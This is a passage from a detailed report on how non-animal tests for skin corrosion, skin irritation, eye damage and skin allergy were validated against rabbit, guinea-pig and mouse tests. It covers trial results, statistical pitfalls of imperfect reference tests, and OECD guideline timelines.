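- Laboratories have tried it on a minimum list of reference chemicals, drawn from those used to validate the original.
- Its accuracy and reliability on that list are comparable to the original's.

The product still needs independent peer review. For corrosion, OECD experts agreed on 12 chemicals, six corrosive (including dilute sulphuric acid) and six non-corrosive (including eugenol, the main component of clove oil). Testing each chemical three times at each of three laboratories takes 108 runs, a fifth of the number in the full trial. Three laboratories later tested another product, SkinEthic, with the same 12 chemicals.

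Twelve chemicals alone are very little evidence. By Wilson's formula, a product that correctly identified all six corrosives could still have a true sensitivity as low as 61%. The OECD also wants reference chemicals that gave consistent results in the original test, which tends to exclude the borderline ones that would distinguish a good copy from a mediocre one. Performance standards make sense only if most of the evidence for the first product also applies to the copy, and that depends on how similar the two are. ICCVAM was apparently less comfortable with this than the OECD, and it asked for more chemicals in its own 2004 standards.

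Performance standards also offered a way around the OECD's bar on patented methods, since a guideline could describe the method in general terms and accept any product that met the standards. Disagreement over how general the text should be had already delayed OECD adoption of the corrosion test. The EU adopted the test as an official method in mid-2000, which made non-animal testing for corrosion mandatory there, according to *ECVAM's activities in validating alternative tests for skin corrosion and irritation*. At the OECD, countries withheld consensus mainly because the draft required the exact set-up used in the validation study. Two expert consultations had resolved this by the end of 2001, and the guideline, TG 431, followed in 2004. The OECD added more skin models to it in 2013, 2016 and 2019 (OECD, 2020).

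TG 431 did not end the use of rabbits. A chemical that doesn't corrode skin may still irritate it, and ICCVAM recommended in 2002 that a negative corrosion result be followed by a rabbit test.

### The irritation trial of the 2000s

Irritation tests were harder to validate than corrosion tests. *A prevalidation study on in vitro tests for acute skin irritation* (Fentem, Briggs and colleagues, 2001) covers five candidates studied in 1999 and 2000. Two weren't reproducible enough. The other three, EPISKIN, EpiDerm and a test on mouse skin, were reproducible but did not predict irritation well enough on the 20 chemicals tried. Their developers improved them over the next few years, and the 42-hour wait dates from this period.

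Because the developers had made these improvements using the same 20 chemicals, ECVAM split the full trial into two phases. *The ECVAM International Validation Study on In Vitro Tests for Acute Skin Irritation* (Spielmann, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) describes both. In the first phase, one laboratory per test tried 20 new coded chemicals. The mouse-skin test got 9 right, worse than guessing, and the managers dropped it. EPISKIN got 16 right and EpiDerm got 15.

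For the second phase, a committee screened about 5,100 chemicals and chose 60, but two were excluded for confidentiality reasons. The remaining 58 (25 irritants and 33 non-irritants by the rabbit test) included 18 from the first phase. L'Oréal, Unilever and Sanofi tested EPISKIN, while ZEBET (Germany's national centre for alternatives to animal testing), BASF and an American institute tested EpiDerm. An outside firm coded and shipped the samples, and the laboratories could not contact one another during testing. Each laboratory tested every chemical in three runs, with three pieces of tissue per run.

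| Measure | EPISKIN | EpiDerm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 56% |
| Specificity | 81% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% |
| Agreement within laboratories, valid runs only | 94% | 96% |
| Agreement between laboratories, valid runs only | 51 of 57 (89%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| Agreement between laboratories, all runs | 50 of 58 (86%) | 43 of 58 (74%) |

L'Oréal made EPISKIN, led its testing and had a representative on the management team. Its laboratory identified 72% of irritants, compared with 84% at Unilever, so L'Oréal's stake in the test doesn't seem to have inflated the result.

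The last two rows deserve more suspicion. A run was invalid if its three pieces of tissue gave results too far apart. Excluding such runs is reasonable, since a working laboratory would repeat them too. But it also raises EpiDerm's agreement from 74% to 90%, past the 80% target typical of these tests. The managers had discussed preliminary results in 2005 before they decided, at their final meeting in 2006, to put the main emphasis on valid runs. To their credit, they published both sets of figures.

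Borderline chemicals account for a good part of the errors. At the time, the EU labelled a chemical an irritant if its rabbit score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was at least 2. In the published list, 12 of the 25 irritants have a median score of exactly 2.0, including all three that EPISKIN missed in every run. Under the UN's Globally Harmonized System, those 12 are only mild irritants, a class that neither skin model could identify. The test's measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on where lawmakers set the cutoff.

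That excuse doesn't apply to EpiDerm, which missed seven irritants in every run, including three with scores of 2.7 or more. One of the three, bromohexane, had apparently reacted with the plastic of the test plates. The two products used nearly the same protocol and the same cut-off, yet their sensitivity differed by 18 percentage points. That difference should worry a company that hopes to validate a similar product on a short list of chemicals.

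### Trying to rescue the sensitivity

After the first phase, the managers saw that missed irritants were the main problem. For chemicals that left more than half the cells alive, they therefore also measured how much interleukin-1α, a protein involved in inflammation, the tissue released. In EpiDerm, this made the results worse overall, and the managers abandoned it. At ZEBET, sensitivity rose from 56% to 72%, but specificity fell from 91% to 67%. ZEBET also began a separate study with a longer exposure.

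In EPISKIN, the extra measurement raised sensitivity from 75% to 91% with hardly any loss of specificity. Under the original rule, a chemical counted as an irritant if it raised interleukin-1α fivefold over the harmless control. But the controls averaged 6 picograms per millilitre at L'Oréal, 15 at Unilever and 32 at Sanofi, so the rule set a different threshold in each laboratory. The study's statistician replaced it with a fixed threshold of 60, chosen because it gave the best score on the same data used to calculate the 91%. Spielmann and colleagues acknowledged that the new rule needed confirmation on other chemicals.

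In April 2007, ECVAM's scientific advisory committee endorsed EPISKIN as a replacement for the rabbit test based on cell survival alone, and called interleukin-1α a useful addition. For EpiDerm, it accepted only the positive results, said that negative ones might need further testing, and asked for a more sensitive protocol.

Spielmann and colleagues thought regulators should trust negative results from both models. Because only about 8% of new chemicals irritate skin, they calculated that over 95% of either test's negatives would be correct, but about three-quarters of EPISKIN's positives would be wrong. The calculation is right, but the 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a test that classified every chemical as a non-irritant would be correct about 92% of the time. The better argument for EPISKIN is that it detects three-quarters of irritants, and many of those it misses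 are borderline in the rabbit test.

### How long it took

| Step | Corrosion | Irritation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol published | 1996 (an early EpiDerm version) | 2005 (the improved protocols) |
| Prevalidation | 1993–1994 | 1999–2000 |
| Full trial | 1996–1997 | November 2003 to June 2006 |
| Review completed in Europe | 1998 for EPISKIN, 2000 for EpiDerm | April 2007 for EPISKIN |
| Test Guideline adopted | TG 431, 2004 | TG 439, July 2010 |

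The corrosion dates are approximate, because the OECD also gives 1994–1995 for the prevalidation. The national co-ordinators endorsed the draft of TG 431 in 2002, according to *The EpiDerm Skin Corrosion Test*, and the OECD adopted it two years later.

Some estimates say that validating the irritation tests took five to seven years. That is right if measured from the start of the full trial in November 2003 to the adoption of TG 439, which took six years and eight months. The trial and its review alone took three years and five months. From the start of prevalidation, the European endorsement took about eight years and the guideline about eleven. Laboratory work was a small part of any of these totals. The organisers sent out the first chemicals for the main phase in September 2004, and all six laboratories had submitted their cell-survival results by the end of 2005.

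## Replacing the rabbit eye test

Toxicologists began trying to replace the rabbit eye test before the skin trials started, and took much longer to succeed. By 1999 they had probably put more effort into replacing it than into replacing all other short-term animal tests combined, according to *Eye Irritation Testing*, an ECVAM workshop report by Balls, Berg and colleagues. The first OECD guidelines for replacements that cover the full range of eye damage appeared in 2022. One reason for the delay is that the rabbit test often gives a different result when repeated, which limits how closely any other test can match it.

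### A test from 1944

John Draize and two colleagues published the rabbit eye test in 1944, and laboratories still use it with small changes. A technician puts 0.1 millilitres of a liquid, or up to 0.1 grams of a powder, into a rabbit's eye and examines the eye 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours later. If there is damage, the laboratory watches for up to 21 days to see whether it heals. Under the OECD's current guideline, *Test No. 405* (2023), the laboratory starts with one rabbit. If the chemical doesn't corrode the eye, it confirms the result on up to two more rabbits, preferably one at a time. The guideline also describes anaesthetics and painkillers to limit the animals' distress.

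The technician scores four effects by looking at the eye. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, call the scoring rules subjective and give these scales:

| Part of the eye | What the technician looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cornea (the clear front surface) | Cloudiness and ulcers | 0–4 |
| Iris | Swelling and excess blood | 0–2 |
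| Conjunctiva (the membrane over the white of the eye and inside the lids) | Redness | 0–3 |
| Conjunctiva | Swelling | 0–4 |

The UN's classification system turns the scores into three classes:

- Category 1 means serious damage. A chemical belongs here if any effect remains on day 21 in even one rabbit, or if one rabbit's cornea ever scores 4. It also belongs here if the average score over the first three days is at least 3 for the cornea, or above 1.5 for the iris, in at least 60% of the rabbits.
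- Category 2 means irritation that heals within 21 days. In at least 60% of the rabbits, the average score must reach 1 for the cornea or iris, or 2 for the conjunctiva. Some authorities split this class into 2A and a milder 2B, which heals within seven days.
- Everything else is unclassified and needs no warning label for eye damage.

The OECD adopted the Draize test as a guideline in 1981, 15 years before the Solna workshop agreed on what validation required. It is one of the older animal tests that became the standard for judging new tests without being formally validated, as the OECD acknowledges in GD 34. This is reasonable in one respect, because the OECD considers relevance easier to establish when the effect observed in a test is the same one that regulators worry about, and a rabbit can show whether an injured eye heals, which a dish of cells can't. But decades of use don't show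 how often a second laboratory would have reached the same result. According to Luechtefeld and colleagues, Weil and Scala had already described problems with the test's reproducibility in 1971.

### The trials of the 1990s

Between 1988 and the late 1990s, governments and the cosmetics industry ran several large studies of possible replacements. Balls and colleagues reviewed them, including these five:

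| Study | Tests | Laboratories | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government, 1988–1994 | 2 | 13, then 2 | 34 chemicals, then 166 more |
| Japanese health ministry and cosmetics industry, from 1991 | 12 | 27 | 38 cosmetic ingredients |
| US regulatory agencies, 1991–1994 | 29 | 41 | Existing results, in over 60 data sets |
| European Commission and British Home Office, reported in 1995 | 9 | 37 | 60 chemicals |
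| COLIPA, the European cosmetics association, from 1993 | 10 | 32 | 23 cosmetic ingredients and 32 finished products |

None of them found a test that could replace the rabbit for every kind of chemical and every level of damage.

The Commission and Home Office study was the most ambitious. Some of its nine tests used cell cultures, the membrane of a hen's egg, or eyes or corneas from dead rabbits, chickens and cows. Another, EYTEX, is a cell-free test that measures how much protein a chemical makes clump together. Laboratories running the same test mostly agreed with one another, but the tests predicted the rabbit results poorly. The organisers compared each test's results with a number that combines the rabbit scores on a scale from 0 to 110. Correlations were typically below 0.6, and a prediction could often be off by more than 40 points in either direction.

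Leon Bruner and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate how much of this failure came from variation in the rabbit scores. They found that even if a new test were perfectly reproducible, this variation would limit the correlation to between 0.89 and 0.95 for chemicals scoring from 0 to 100. The nine tests fell far short of that, so the variation accounts for only part of the failure. For chemicals scoring from 0 to 40, which is typical of cosmetic ingredients, the limit was between 0.65 and 0.80, so a cosmetics company's test could be very good and still show a mediocre correlation.

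Some of the other errors are arguably the rabbit test's. Technicians place powders under the rabbit's eyelid, where they can stay for up to 24 hours, scratching the eye as well as poisoning it. Sodium perborate, a bleaching agent, caused only slight or moderate clouding of the cornea after an hour, but in two rabbits the clouding was worst on day 21. The chemical therefore counts as causing serious damage, although several of the new tests gave it low scores. Balls and colleagues point out that a person who gets powder in the eye by accident wouldn't be exposed for so long. Four other solids in the study showed the same pattern.

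In the German study, the organisers developed rules for identifying severe irritants from two tests, one on hen's eggs and one on mouse cells. The EU then changed its definition so that lasting damage was enough to make a chemical a severe irritant, and the rules no longer predicted the class well enough. The organisers also had to discard 57 of their 200 chemicals because of poor data. They fitted new rules to the results they already had and concluded that the two tests together could identify severe irritants. German authorities had been accepting positive results from the egg test since 1992, two years before the study ended.

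Learning from the earlier work, COLIPA required every test developer in its own study to state in advance how to convert a result into a prediction. The study began in 1993, according to the Danish EPA's *Alternatives to animal experiments for eye irritation*. Three of the ten tests looked promising. One of them, which used cultured tissue, predicted every rabbit score within its stated margin at one laboratory, but seven results fell outside the margin at the other.

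These studies had mostly assessed each test as a full replacement for the rabbit test, and had often included tests whose protocols weren't ready. This is partly why prevalidation became routine.

### How often rabbit tests agree

Barroso, Pfannenbecker and colleagues (2016), in *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data*, collected 681 rabbit studies of 634 chemicals. A few dozen chemicals had more than one study, and the OECD's *Supporting Document on Defined Approach for Surfactants for Serious Eye Damage* (2025) gives the results for those:

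| Class found by at least one study | Chemicals | Same class in every study |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Category 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Unclassified | 19 | 17 (89%) |

A chemical with conflicting results appears in two rows. Counting each chemical once leaves 40, of which 32 (80%) got the same class every time. That matches the usual target for agreement between laboratories, so the rabbit test would just pass, but only because the count includes chemicals that no study put in a hazard class. Of the other 23, only 15 (65%) got the same class every time.

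Most of these chemicals had exactly two studies. Assuming all of them did, a second study confirmed a Category 1 result about 79% of the time, a Category 2 result 50% of the time and an unclassified result 94% of the time.

Luechtefeld and colleagues got similar figures for the two extremes from a much larger source, the files that companies submit under REACH. Among 491 substances with repeated tests, a Category 1 result recurred 73% of the time and a negative result 94% of the time. A Category 2A result, which falls between the two, recurred only 33% of the time, and the next test was negative 59% of the time.

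The REACH figures need some caution. Of the 9,782 studies in the files, 2,076 were results borrowed from a similar substance. Sixty-nine substances had exactly 45 studies each, which suggests that companies copied one set of studies across a family of chemicals rather than testing each chemical 45 times. Barroso and colleagues' data are cleaner but cover far fewer repeats, and laboratories may have been more likely to retest a chemical if the first result looked odd. Still, in both sources, results were fairly repeatable at the extremes and much less so in between.

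In a third analysis, according to the OECD, Adriaens and colleagues pooled individual rabbits from 2,089 studies by the class of the chemical they had received. They then simulated 10,000 chemicals per class, drawing three rabbits at random for each. At least 8% of the simulated Category 1 solids came out as Category 2, and about 13% of the Category 2 solids came out as unclassified. Fewer than 1% moved to a more severe class. That low figure is partly a result of the method, because one rabbit with lasting damage puts a chemical in Category 1, so the Category 2 pool contains no such rabbits.

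### Scoring a good test against a bad reference

When the rabbit test misclassifies a chemical, a new test that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. These errors can lower the new test's score substantially.

Let $\pi$ be the share of chemicals that really do harm the eye. Let $Se_N$ and $Sp_N$ be the new test's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ the rabbit test's. If the two tests make their errors independently, the new test's sensitivity will appear to be

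$$\frac{\pi\,Se_N\,Se_R+(1-\pi)(1-Sp_N)(1-Sp_R)}{\pi\,Se_R+(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

The bottom line is the share of chemicals that the rabbit test flags, rightly or wrongly. The top line is the share that both tests flag. The apparent specificity follows in the same way from the chemicals that the rabbit test clears:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,Sp_N\,Sp_R+\pi(1-Se_N)(1-Se_R)}{(1-\pi)\,Sp_R+\pi(1-Se_R)}$$

For a perfect new test, $Se_N$ and $Sp_N$ are both 1, and the first formula shrinks to

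$$\frac{\pi\,Se_R}{\pi\,Se_R+(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

This is the proportion of the rabbit test's positive results that are right.

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 chemicals harm the eye, which is close to the share that Luechtefeld and colleagues found among substances with rabbit results. Suppose also that the rabbit test catches 80% of the harmful chemicals and clears 90% of the harmless ones. (These two figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) The rabbit test would then flag 200 harmful chemicals and 75 harmless ones. Of those 275, a perfect test would flag only the 200 harmful ones, so a study that used the rabbit results as its reference would report the perfect test's sensitivity as 73%, even though it had missed no irritants.

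With the same invented error rates, the result changes a good deal with the mix of chemicals:

| Chemicals that really harm the eye | Perfect test: apparent sensitivity | Perfect test: apparent specificity | Second rabbit test: apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 72% |
| 25% | 73% | 93% | 61% |
| 10% | 47% | 98% | 43% |

The last column treats a repeat of the rabbit test as if it were the new test. When harmful chemicals are rare, a perfect test looks hardly better than a repeat of the rabbit test.

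The perfect test's scores don't depend on the assumption of independence, because it makes no errors. For any other test, the formula holds only if the test is no more likely to fail on chemicals that the rabbit test gets wrong than on others of the same true class. Often it will be more likely to, because both tests may misclassify borderline chemicals, or a developer may have adjusted the new test's cut-off until it matched the rabbit results. Shared errors make the new test look better than it is. A test that matched every rabbit result would have an apparent sensitivity of 100% while missing one harmful chemical in five.

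A low score is therefore weak evidence against a test, and a high score may partly reflect mistakes that both tests make. Repeating the rabbit test once doesn't show how much its own errors affect the score. Pairs of results give only two quantities, how often the test is positive and how often two results agree, but there are three unknowns: the rabbit test's sensitivity, its specificity and the true share of harmful chemicals.

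Study managers can reduce the problem by choosing chemicals with better rabbit data. For its work on surfactants (soaps, detergents and similar chemicals), the OECD required scores for each individual rabbit and excluded any surfactant with conflicting studies. This removes some wrong results, but not those for chemicals that only one laboratory tested, because they can't have conflicting studies.

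### Smaller jobs for the same tests

Several of the tests that failed in the 1990s were later put forward for narrower uses. In 2009 the OECD adopted two of them as guidelines, one using corneas from slaughtered cattle (TG 437) and one using the eyes of slaughtered chickens (TG 438). In the cattle test, a technician applies the chemical to the cornea, then measures how much light still passes through and how much dye leaks across. At first the guidelines could be used only to identify chemicals that cause serious damage. In 2013 the OECD also allowed laboratories to use them to identify chemicals that need no label. European and American reviewers both judged the isolated rabbit eye test insufficiently validated in 2007, according to the CCAC's *Eye Irritation/Corrosion*, although the EU had accepted its positive results for severe irritants since 2002.

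EYTEX also returned in a later form. EURL ECVAM (2016), ECVAM's successor, traces a test called Ocular Irritection to EYTEX, and that test is now in TG 496.

| Guideline | What the laboratory uses | Classes it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| TG 437 | Cow corneas | Category 1, unclassified |
| TG 438 | Chicken eyes | Category 1, unclassified |
| TG 496 | Cell-free mixtures | Category 1, unclassified |
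| TG 492 | Cultured human cornea-like tissue | Unclassified |
| TG 492B | Cultured human cornea-like tissue | All three |
| TG 467 | Fixed combinations of tests | All three |

Category 2 is the hardest category to predict, as expected from how poorly rabbit tests reproduce it. TG 467 mostly assigns it by elimination, using defined approaches, which are fixed rules that turn several results into one prediction without expert judgement. For a liquid surfactant, a laboratory can first put the chemical on cultured cornea tissue. If more than 60% of the cells survive, the chemical is unclassified. Otherwise, the laboratory exposes a layer of rabbit cornea cells to a 0.5% solution for five minutes. If 20% or fewer survive, the chemical goes in Category 1. If more survive, it goes in Category 2. The laboratory can also do the steps in the reverse order, which saves work if it expects serious damage.

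For other liquids, one approach combines cornea tissue and cow corneas with physical properties such as solubility in water. A second combines cow corneas with the short test on rabbit cells. The approach for solids uses cornea tissue and cow corneas. The OECD's *Draft Updated TG 467* (2023) gives the results for liquids and solids, and the OECD's supporting document gives those for surfactants, along with the minimum scores that its experts had agreed for liquids:

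| Approach | Chemicals | Category 1 correct | Category 2 correct | Unclassified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids, with EpiOcular tissue | 94 | 76.5% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Liquids, with SkinEthic tissue | 86 | 76.5% | 68.7% | 79.7% |
| Liquids, with rabbit cells | 164 | 81.2% | 56.3% | 85.3% |
| Solids | 109 | 77.4% | 52.3% | 70.0% |
| Surfactants | 50 | 91.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Minimum score | | 75% | 50% | 70% |

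A result is "correct" here if it agrees with the rabbit test. The minimums for the two hazard classes are close to the 79% and 50% that a second rabbit study would score, which seems sensible. The minimum for unclassified chemicals is well below the 94% that a second rabbit study would score, so the OECD tolerates more false alarms. It is much stricter about dangerous errors, and allows at most 5% of Category 1 chemicals to come out as unclassified.

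These scores are probably slightly too high, because they come from the same chemicals that the OECD used to choose the combinations. The OECD reasonably left out some combinations that missed its criteria, including one for solids that used EpiOcular tissue.

The surfactant approach has the best figures for the hazard classes and the least evidence behind them. It was tested on 50 samples, but these contained only 33 different surfactants, some at several dilutions. The Commission and Home Office study had the same weakness, since its 12 surfactants were six at various strengths. Only ten of the 50 samples were in Category 2, and when the OECD asked agencies and companies for more, it got one. The approach classified seven of the ten correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. It also exceeded the OECD's 5% limit on unclassified chemicals that come out as Category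 1, because one error among 17 unclassified samples is 5.9%. That error was on a 3% solution of sodium lauryl sulphate, a common detergent, which had clouded the corneas of three of six rabbits on the first day. The OECD adopted the approach anyway and advised caution with Category 2 predictions. The approach did not label any of the 33 harmful samples as harmless, which matters more for safety.

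None of the approaches separates 2A from 2B, and some of those for liquids exclude mixtures. Even so, for new industrial chemicals, the EPA (2024) prefers methods that use human cells or tissue and can assess the full range of severity, such as TG 492B. It does not encourage new rabbit eye tests.

### Timeline

The OECD published TG 467 and TG 492B on 30 June 2022 (ESTIV, *OECD published 6 new test guidelines*). Information on changes since then comes mainly from the yearly summaries by ICAPO's secretariat, *OECD Releases 2024 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2024) and *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025). The 2026 summary lists no new or updated eye guideline, but ICAPO (2026) reports that work has begun on a second method for TG 492B, one that measures how long a chemical takes to kill cultured cornea tissue.

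| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | Draize and colleagues publish the rabbit test |
| 1981 | The OECD adopts it as TG 405 |
| 1988 | The German study of two alternatives begins |
| 1995 | The Commission and Home Office study reports that none of nine tests is good enough |
| 2009 | The OECD adopts the cow and chicken eye tests for serious damage |
| 2013 | The OECD extends both to chemicals that need no label |
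| June 2022 | TG 467 (for liquids) and TG 492B become the first guidelines to cover all three classes without live animals |
| June 2024 | The OECD extends TG 467 to solids and adds OptiSafe, another cell-free test, to TG 496 |
| June 2025 | The OECD extends TG 467 to surfactants |
| August 2026 | ICAPO reports the new project to revise TG 492B |

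## Skin allergy tests: from mice to combinations of laboratory tests

Regulators moved away from guinea pigs in skin allergy testing in two stages. Around 2000 they accepted a test on mice, and in 2021 the OECD adopted rules for combining laboratory tests that need no live animals. As with the eye tests, each new method had to match an animal test that was itself sometimes inaccurate, but for skin allergy, toxicologists also had a fair number of results from human volunteers.

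### The mouse lymph node test

Toxicologists call a chemical that can cause a skin allergy a sensitiser. The allergy develops in two phases. The first exposure primes the immune system, often without any visible effect, and a later exposure brings on the rash. The guinea-pig tests cover both phases, because a technician exposes 10 to 20 animals to the chemical twice and then looks for skin reactions.

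The murine local lymph node assay (LLNA) covers only the first phase, so the mice never develop the rash. A technician applies the chemical to the ears of four or five mice on three days in a row, then injects a radioactive building block of DNA a few days later. If the immune system has responded to the chemical, cells multiply in the lymph nodes that drain the ear and take up the radioactive material. The laboratory removes the nodes and calculates a stimulation index:

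$$\text{stimulation index}=\frac{\text{average radioactivity in nodes from treated mice}}{\text{average radioactivity in nodes from control mice}}$$

A chemical with an index of 3 or more counts as a sensitiser. The LLNA's developers said this number was arbitrary, and that they chose it because it worked well on known sensitisers. NICEATM, ICCVAM's support centre, later tried other cut-offs on 105 chemicals with guinea-pig results. Accuracy was 78% with a cut-off of 2, 83% with 3 and 82% with 4. On 60 chemicals with human data, a cut-off of 2.5 correctly classified three more chemicals than a cut-off of 3. Any cut-off between about 2.5 and 4, including 3, would therefore have been reasonable.

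### ICCVAM's first review

According to NICEATM, the LLNA was the first method to go through ICCVAM's validation process. Scientists from Procter & Gamble, Zeneca and Unilever submitted it in January 1998. An independent panel met on 17 September 1998, and ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* (1999) appeared the following February. The review took only 13 months because it relied mainly on studies the companies had been running and publishing for most of the decade, and ICCVAM did not organise a new trial.

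The panel had data on 209 chemicals. Many of these also had results from guinea pigs or humans:

| Comparison | Chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLNA against guinea-pig tests | 126 | 87% | 82% | 86% |
| LLNA against human data | 74 | 72% | 67% | 72% |
| Guinea-pig tests against human data | 62 | 71% | 100% | 73% |

The last two rows support the LLNA because they show that it agreed with the human data about as often as the guinea-pig tests did. On the 57 chemicals with results from the LLNA, the standard guinea-pig tests and humans, each animal method matched the human results 41 times.

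The human data were weak, however. Only six of the 74 chemicals were non-sensitisers, so a test that classified every chemical as a sensitiser would have been 92% accurate. For the guinea-pig tests there were only three, so their specificity of 100% means very little. More than half of the chemicals with human data came from the panels of known allergens that dermatologists use to diagnose patients, and the reviewers warned that a few of these chemicals may cause allergies only rarely.

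The LLNA wrongly flagged sodium lauryl sulphate, a detergent that irritates skin without causing an allergy, and it missed nickel sulphate, although nickel allergy is common. The developers called the nickel result "as unsurprising as it is unimportant", since nobody is inventing new metals. The panel disagreed because companies invent new compounds that contain metals, particularly petroleum additives.

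### What the panel couldn't check

The companies' first submission contained little more than a table of pluses and minuses. NICEATM and the panel had to find the stimulation indices in published papers. They couldn't confirm the positive results for four chemicals, so they counted these as negative, which helped lower the agreement with guinea-pig tests from 88% to 86%. They also left out benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, because six studies of it gave equivocal results. Leaving it out was understandable, but it removed a chemical on which the test was known to be unreliable.

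There was even less evidence that laboratories agreed with each other. Across several studies, laboratories agreed on 82% of 49 chemicals, but in nearly all of these studies the staff knew which chemicals they were testing. The one study that used coded samples did so for only 20 of its 25 chemicals. Four laboratories agreed on 18 of the 25 (72%), which would miss the 80% target typical of later trials. The panel knew of other blinded studies but couldn't see their data, which were proprietary.

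Five laboratories estimated what concentration of eugenol, a component of clove oil, triples the radioactivity. Their estimates ranged from 5.8% to 14.5%, though all five would have classified eugenol as a sensitiser.

The panel unanimously recommended the LLNA as a stand-alone alternative to the guinea-pig tests, provided that laboratories changed the protocol to measure each mouse separately, analyse the results statistically and include a known sensitiser in every study. Most of the existing data came from lymph nodes pooled across mice, which made that statistical analysis impossible. The panel therefore endorsed a somewhat different procedure from the one that had produced most of the evidence. The changes were probably improvements, and the test had worked despite small variations before. The panel also asked for audits of at least three of the studies.

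Nobody had examined the guinea-pig tests as closely as the LLNA, and the reviewers knew of no study of how well guinea-pig results reproduced within or between laboratories. If the reviewers had held the LLNA to a stricter standard, regulators would have kept using the guinea-pig tests, which were backed by even less evidence of reliability and caused the animals more pain.

After ICCVAM recommended the LLNA, the OECD adopted it as TG 429 in 2002, and the EPA added it to its own test guideline in 2003. ICCVAM later recommended a revised protocol that uses 20% fewer mice and a reduced version that can use 40% fewer, according to the trade publication HBW Insight.

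### Four steps to an allergy

The LLNA measures a late step in a process that toxicologists now understand fairly well. The OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), the original text of Guideline 497, describes four steps:

1. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin.
2. Keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, respond with inflammation and switch on protective genes.
3. Dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to foreign material, become active.
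4. T cells, the immune cells responsible for this kind of allergy, multiply in the lymph nodes.

The LLNA detects the fourth step. The first three are simpler to reproduce without an animal, and developers produced a test for each:

| Test | Step | What the laboratory does | Positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA) | 1 | Mixes the chemical with two peptides (short protein fragments) for 24 hours | On average, more than 6.38% of the peptides are used up |
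| KeratinoSens | 2 | Exposes skin cells for 48 hours; they carry an added gene that produces light when a protective response begins | Light rises more than 1.5-fold while over 70% of cells survive |
| Human cell line activation test (h-CLAT) | 3 | Exposes cells that behave like dendritic cells for 24 hours | Either of two surface proteins rises enough (CD86 1.5-fold, CD54 twofold) while over half the cells survive |

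All three tests went through ring trials. The OECD's *Impact of borderline results on the performances of the 2o3 Defined Approach* (2026) reports that the trials covered 24 chemicals in three laboratories for the DPRA, 28 in five for KeratinoSens and 24 in four for h-CLAT. Givaudan, the fragrance company that developed KeratinoSens, co-ordinated its trial, and EURL ECVAM's scientific committee then reviewed it independently.

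Experts from Germany, Switzerland and industry later used the data from these trials to work out how close to a cut-off a result must be before a repeat might well reverse it. They took the typical spread of repeated runs in each laboratory and averaged it across laboratories. For a cut-off $c$, the borderline range is roughly

$$\frac{c}{k}\ \text{ to }\ c\,k$$

where $k$ is about 1.30 for the DPRA, 1.11 for KeratinoSens, and 1.23 and 1.27 for the two proteins in h-CLAT. The DPRA's range is 4.95% to 8.32%, for instance. KeratinoSens looks much the most precise, but a chemical with no effect scores 1 on its scale and 0 on the DPRA's. Compared with the rise needed for a positive result, its borderline range is about as wide as the DPRA's.

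This was better evidence than laboratories had been using. The DPRA guideline already advised repeating a test if the result fell between 3% and 10%. The experts asked the OECD, EURL ECVAM and the test's developer where those numbers came from, but couldn't find out. The 3% limit was hardly measurable, since one of the two peptides typically lost about 4% during an analysis with no test chemical present.

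### Why no single test was enough

The OECD doesn't consider any of the three tests sufficient on its own to replace animal data. Each covers only one step, and a chemical that binds to a peptide in a tube won't necessarily activate immune cells. The tests also have different weaknesses.

Some chemicals cause skin allergy only after oxygen in the air or enzymes in the skin make them more reactive. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) identifies 29 such chemicals, all positive in the LLNA. Leaving out unclear results, the DPRA missed 7 of 26 and KeratinoSens missed 9 of 27, while h-CLAT missed only 1 of 23. But h-CLAT raises more false alarms, wrongly flagging almost half of the chemicals that had not sensitised human volunteers. Its negative results also don't count for very oily chemicals, because it missed too many oily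 sensitisers in an earlier study.

### The two-out-of-three rule

Guideline 497 deals with this by combining tests under fixed rules called defined approaches, the kind TG 467 later used for eye damage. The simplest takes the majority result of the three tests. The laboratory runs any two and runs the third only if they disagree.

Take the manufacturer with the new preservative, and suppose that its laboratory gets these invented results:

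| Test | Result | Borderline range | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | 15% of the peptides used up | 4.95–8.32% | Clear positive |
| KeratinoSens | 1.2-fold rise in light | 1.35–1.67 | Clear negative |
| h-CLAT | 2.3-fold rise in CD86 | 1.22–1.84 | Clear positive |

The first two tests give conflicting results, so the laboratory runs a third, h-CLAT. It is positive, and the preservative is classed as a sensitiser because two of the three results are positive. If the manufacturer had submitted only the KeratinoSens result, the preservative would have looked safe.

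Now suppose CD86 had risen only 1.7-fold and CD54 had shown no clear rise. The CD86 rise is above the 1.5-fold cut-off, so the preservative would still count as a sensitiser on h-CLAT alone. But the rise is also within the borderline range, which leaves one clear positive, one clear negative and one uncertain result. Guideline 497 requires two clear results that agree, so the outcome is "inconclusive". The OECD lets regulators count borderline positives as positives where that suits the purpose, and a regulator who did so would label the preservative a sensitiser. Two countries could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake.

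The skin irritation trials had no inconclusive category. Having one is more honest about uncertainty, but a company whose chemical gets an inconclusive result has to find other evidence. This was the result for 34 (20%) of the 168 chemicals that the OECD's experts used to compare the rule with the LLNA.

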